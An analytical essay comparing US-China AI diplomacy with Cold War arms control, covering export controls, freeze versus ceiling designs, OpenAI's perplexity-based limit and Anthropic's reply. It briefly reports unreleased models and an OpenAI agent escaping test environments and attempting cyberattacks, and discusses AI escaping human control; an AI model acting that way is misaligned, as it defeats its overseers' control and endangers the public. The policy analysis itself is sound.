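The American lead looks longer in chips than in models. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China, which was trying to build its own AI chips, was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese firms could still buy Nvidia's second-best AI chip, the H200, under licence, but had ordered few. That week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on renting computing power in data centres abroad.

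Bessent was talking about the chips China can make. Chinese firms can also import chips and rent computing power, so the gap in what they can use may be smaller. Bessent was also defending export controls, which gave him a reason to stress how well they worked. If both estimates are roughly right, Chinese labs are doing a lot with inferior hardware.

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government kept "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government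 explained what kind of incident would justify a call.

They still had not explained it or announced a date for the session due that month by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, a subject the Chinese summary did not list. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government might mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

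Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but in very general terms. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they left their dispute over chips and export controls unresolved. They planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

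None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. She does not count them as arms control because they would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and because they include no verification or enforcement. The promise about military decisions extends a 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. It governs what armed forces may do with AI and does not restrict the labs.

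The nearest Cold War equivalent to the new channel is the hotline of 1963, which the superpowers set up while the United States was far ahead. Since unequal rivals have agreed to talk before, the new channel is no evidence that the two governments will agree to stop. It may still be worth having. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

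### What to do about an unequal race

McGuire wants Washington to widen its lead in AI until Beijing concludes that it cannot catch up, and only then negotiate. He still thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement to keep either from fielding a dangerous model. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, he has even suggested "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" as one goal of the talks. He objects to negotiating now because, he argues, both governments want to reduce the risks of AI but want leadership more.

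The model for this strategy is Gorbachev's acceptance of the INF Treaty. But his predecessors reacted to American superiority in the 1960s with a huge missile build-up. A wider American lead might likewise persuade Beijing to spend more, and outsiders would have trouble telling early on which reaction was under way.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the same obstacle, arguing that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second. It proposes a mutual agreement to slow AI development, backed by an American threat to throttle trade if China refuses. Goldstein and Salib wrote it shortly after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace, following incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

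In the model from the previous section, rivals can agree when the difference between their forecasts is smaller than what they would give up to avoid the race. McGuire wants to lower China's forecast of how it would do in the race. Goldstein and Salib want to use trade pressure to make racing worse for China. They would also have the United States accept limits, which makes the offer easier for Beijing to defend at home. Their approach could work even if China remains confident about its prospects, but it depends on trade pressure hurting China more than the United States, and on Beijing believing that Washington would lift the pressure once a deal was signed.

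Others would start now with dangers that both countries face. The Brookings analysis opposes treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI development. A columnist in Townhall (2026) urged Trump, before his May visit to Beijing, to compete without restraint in most of AI but seek a framework on weaponised and runaway systems. The two governments have made a small start by planning to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The parity argument does not count against such steps, since neither country would lose its position by taking them.

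Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject limits outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the premise that AI can amplify a state's power, which is why governments are investing so heavily in it. On that view, a limit hurts the leading country most. This is a serious objection to an agreement that broadly restricts useful technology. It has less force against a rule that applies only to models nobody can control, because such a model may not add to its owner's power.

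### A freeze or a common ceiling

Whether a follower should accept a limit depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose the follower is nine months behind the leader and moves at the same speed. If we measure capability in months of progress, with the leader at 0 today, the follower is at −9.

If the leader and the follower both stop today, the follower stays nine months behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If they instead agree to stop at the level the leader will reach in 12 months, the follower catches up in month 21.

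| Month | Leader, with ceiling | Follower, with ceiling | Gap with ceiling | Gap with freeze today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | −3 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 18 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 21 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 |

A leader that cares only about its lead will prefer the freeze, and a follower will prefer the ceiling. The freeze resembles Johnson's 1964 offer. The ceiling is closer to the equal totals agreed at Vladivostok, except that the follower gets time to reach it.

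Whether the follower should accept a freeze also depends on its forecast. If it expects to gain three months on the leader every year, it will catch up in three years without any agreement, so it should refuse. If American chip controls cut its speed by a quarter, it will fall further behind and reach the ceiling only in month 28, and a freeze that leaves it nine months behind becomes better than racing. McGuire's strategy follows this logic.

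The leader gives up more under a ceiling, but it keeps its full lead for a year and part of it for another nine months. It might agree if it expected to lose the lead anyway, as Nixon did with launchers. It might also agree if it thought models above the ceiling were too dangerous for anyone, including itself, to build.

If the ceiling rises over time, someone has to decide when each country may go beyond it, and similar rules can affect the balance differently. Suppose the ceiling lifts for everyone in month 18, after the leader has waited six months. The follower arrives in month 21, so the gap shrinks from nine months to three. But if each country must spend six months proving its own safeguards after it arrives, the leader moves on in month 18 and the follower in month 27, and the nine-month gap returns.

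The follower also has to worry that the leader's researchers will keep finding improvements while the leader waits, even if it doesn't use them yet. With four months' worth of unused improvements, the leader would look equal to the follower in month 21 but could quickly pull four months ahead if the agreement collapsed.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a rising ceiling of this general kind for AI labs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Under the proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor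 what models do.

Altman and Brockman's post did not propose an inspector, a penalty or a level for the first limit, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right about what the post now contains, but a little harsh on a first proposal, since the SALT delegations needed 18 months just to settle what their agreements would cover.

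OpenAI did suggest a measure called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A test splits the text into short pieces called tokens and records the probability *p* the model gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

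OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He reasoned that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so perplexity should track progress better than tests of particular skills. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wanted developers to agree on common limits and keep to them until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. That sounds like a limit that would be lifted for all developers at once, whereas Altman and Brockman's wording would also allow each lab to move past it separately.

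Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he pointed out that loss measures only the first stage of training, so it misses what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. A ceiling on loss would have treated them as equals because their losses were roughly the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability.

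Kaplan also thinks that labs could game the measure, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Gerard Smith gave Nixon much the same warning about partial limits in 1969, and the build-up of MIRVs proved him right.

Labs are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the page into 1,000 tokens averages 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 averages 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per word or per character on the same test text.

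### Counting silos and counting AI

SALT I limited missile silos largely because satellites could photograph them and a silo has only one use. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the photographs don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) ran into this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define what a limit on computing power should cover. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They would rather exempt safety research and some product development, so that companies could use their remaining computing power to make models safer. But each exemption gives a company a reason to relabel its work. They prefer a definition that catches some harmless activities to one that misses important ones.

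Other measures need access to the labs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. It plans to embed outside evaluators who can see internal systems and data. American labs might give one another's auditors this access, but Chinese inspectors who could check how an American lab trains its models might also learn how to copy them. The trade-off that kept inspectors out of Soviet missile bases also applies to AI, and satellites are less able to replace inspectors.

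AI capabilities are also changing quickly. The non-profit research group METR tests models on work relevant to AI research, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Negotiators might spend a year agreeing on a test that the next generation of models makes useless. Missile negotiators faced a milder version of this problem with MIRVs, but they could still count launchers at the end of the talks.

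### How much AI is enough

Nuclear weapons beyond the number needed for retaliation added little security, so the country with fewer could still feel safe, and the country with more could trade some away without losing much.

Nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which further improvement brings no strategic advantage. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times faster. This is evidence against a plateau in the technology, but it does not settle whether each improvement brings a further strategic advantage. A country with missile submarines that survive an attack can still retaliate against a rival with much better AI, unless the AI helps to find or disable the submarines. *The Artificial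 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AI that matches humans in all areas would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive abilities.

Whether a small lead in AI is decisive may matter less than whether the American and Chinese governments believe it is. According to Lonergan, Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and McGuire thinks both countries correctly regard leadership as existential. If a small lead is decisive, China has even more reason to refuse a freeze than the Soviet Union had in 1964. But then parity would not bring agreement either, because each country would fear that the other was about to gain a small lead.

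The belief that second place in AI would be fatal also weakens McGuire's own strategy. Gorbachev could accept worse terms on medium-range missiles because his country could still destroy the United States. But a Chinese government that held this belief would have good reason to keep racing even if its odds of winning were poor.

### Private firms and shared dangers

Governments owned the missiles that SALT I limited, but private firms build the leading American AI models. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq compares this to a nuclear build-up run by competing private labs. She wants the United States and China to sign a deal first so that regulation can follow.

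Because private firms develop AI, limits can begin with a company as well as a government. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". But a president who signed a treaty would also have to make the firms obey it. A common ceiling would let every lab below it catch up, including American ones, so the leading firm faces the same choice as the leading country. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules partly so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

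A greater difference is that an AI that escapes human control could harm the country that built it as well as its rival. A missile threatens the country it is aimed at, and its owner gains nothing by dismantling it alone. Because the risk from AI is shared, a country far ahead might still want to stop at a ceiling.

The strength of this reason depends on the odds. Suppose the leader gains 1 if it goes beyond the ceiling safely and loses 20 if it loses control. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below about 5 percent. A government that puts the chance at 2 percent will continue, and one that puts it at 10 percent will want to stop, even though both place the same values on leadership and safety. Better evidence about the risk could lead them to agree without changing the balance between them. The dispute over missile numbers has no close parallel to this.

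A country's restraint gives it little protection if its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Bessent had a similar fear but argued that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A shared danger makes an unequal agreement more plausible than the nuclear record suggests, but only if each government fears the technology itself at least as much as it fears the other's version of it.

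### The nuclear precedent for optimism

Some people take comfort from the world's survival of the nuclear arms race. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a 2023 essay on Henry Kissinger's website, opens with the fact that since 1945 no country has used nuclear weapons in war, which few people expected at the time. The superpowers had no limit on strategic arms for the first 27 years, so agreements like SALT I cannot explain how the world survived that period, though it does show that a long delay in limiting arms need not end in catastrophe.

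The world got through the 27 years before the 1972 limits without a nuclear war, but this is weak evidence of how likely catastrophe was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would have had a 76 percent chance of avoiding one for 27 years. At 2 percent a year the chance would have been 58 percent, and at 5 percent it would have been 25 percent. Survival is compatible with any of these risks, and it is also the only outcome after which anyone would be left to write the history.

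The peace also depended on deterrence, which may not carry over to AI. Leaders chose not to attack because they feared retaliation. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, and a model that escapes its developers' control could do harm without any leader deciding to attack.

The Cold War delay also does not mean that limits on AI must take decades. For most of that time Washington had not proposed limits on strategic arms as a separate subject. People are already proposing limits on AI, and they can draw on ideas about ceilings and verification that nobody had in 1946. But the delay harmed the superpowers even though they avoided war. The United States went from its first MIRV test to deployment in 22 months, and after that neither country could get rid of the weapon on terms the other would accept. A ceiling on AI is likewise easier to agree on before the leader has built what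 the ceiling would forbid. In the example above, that leaves 12 months to reach an agreement.
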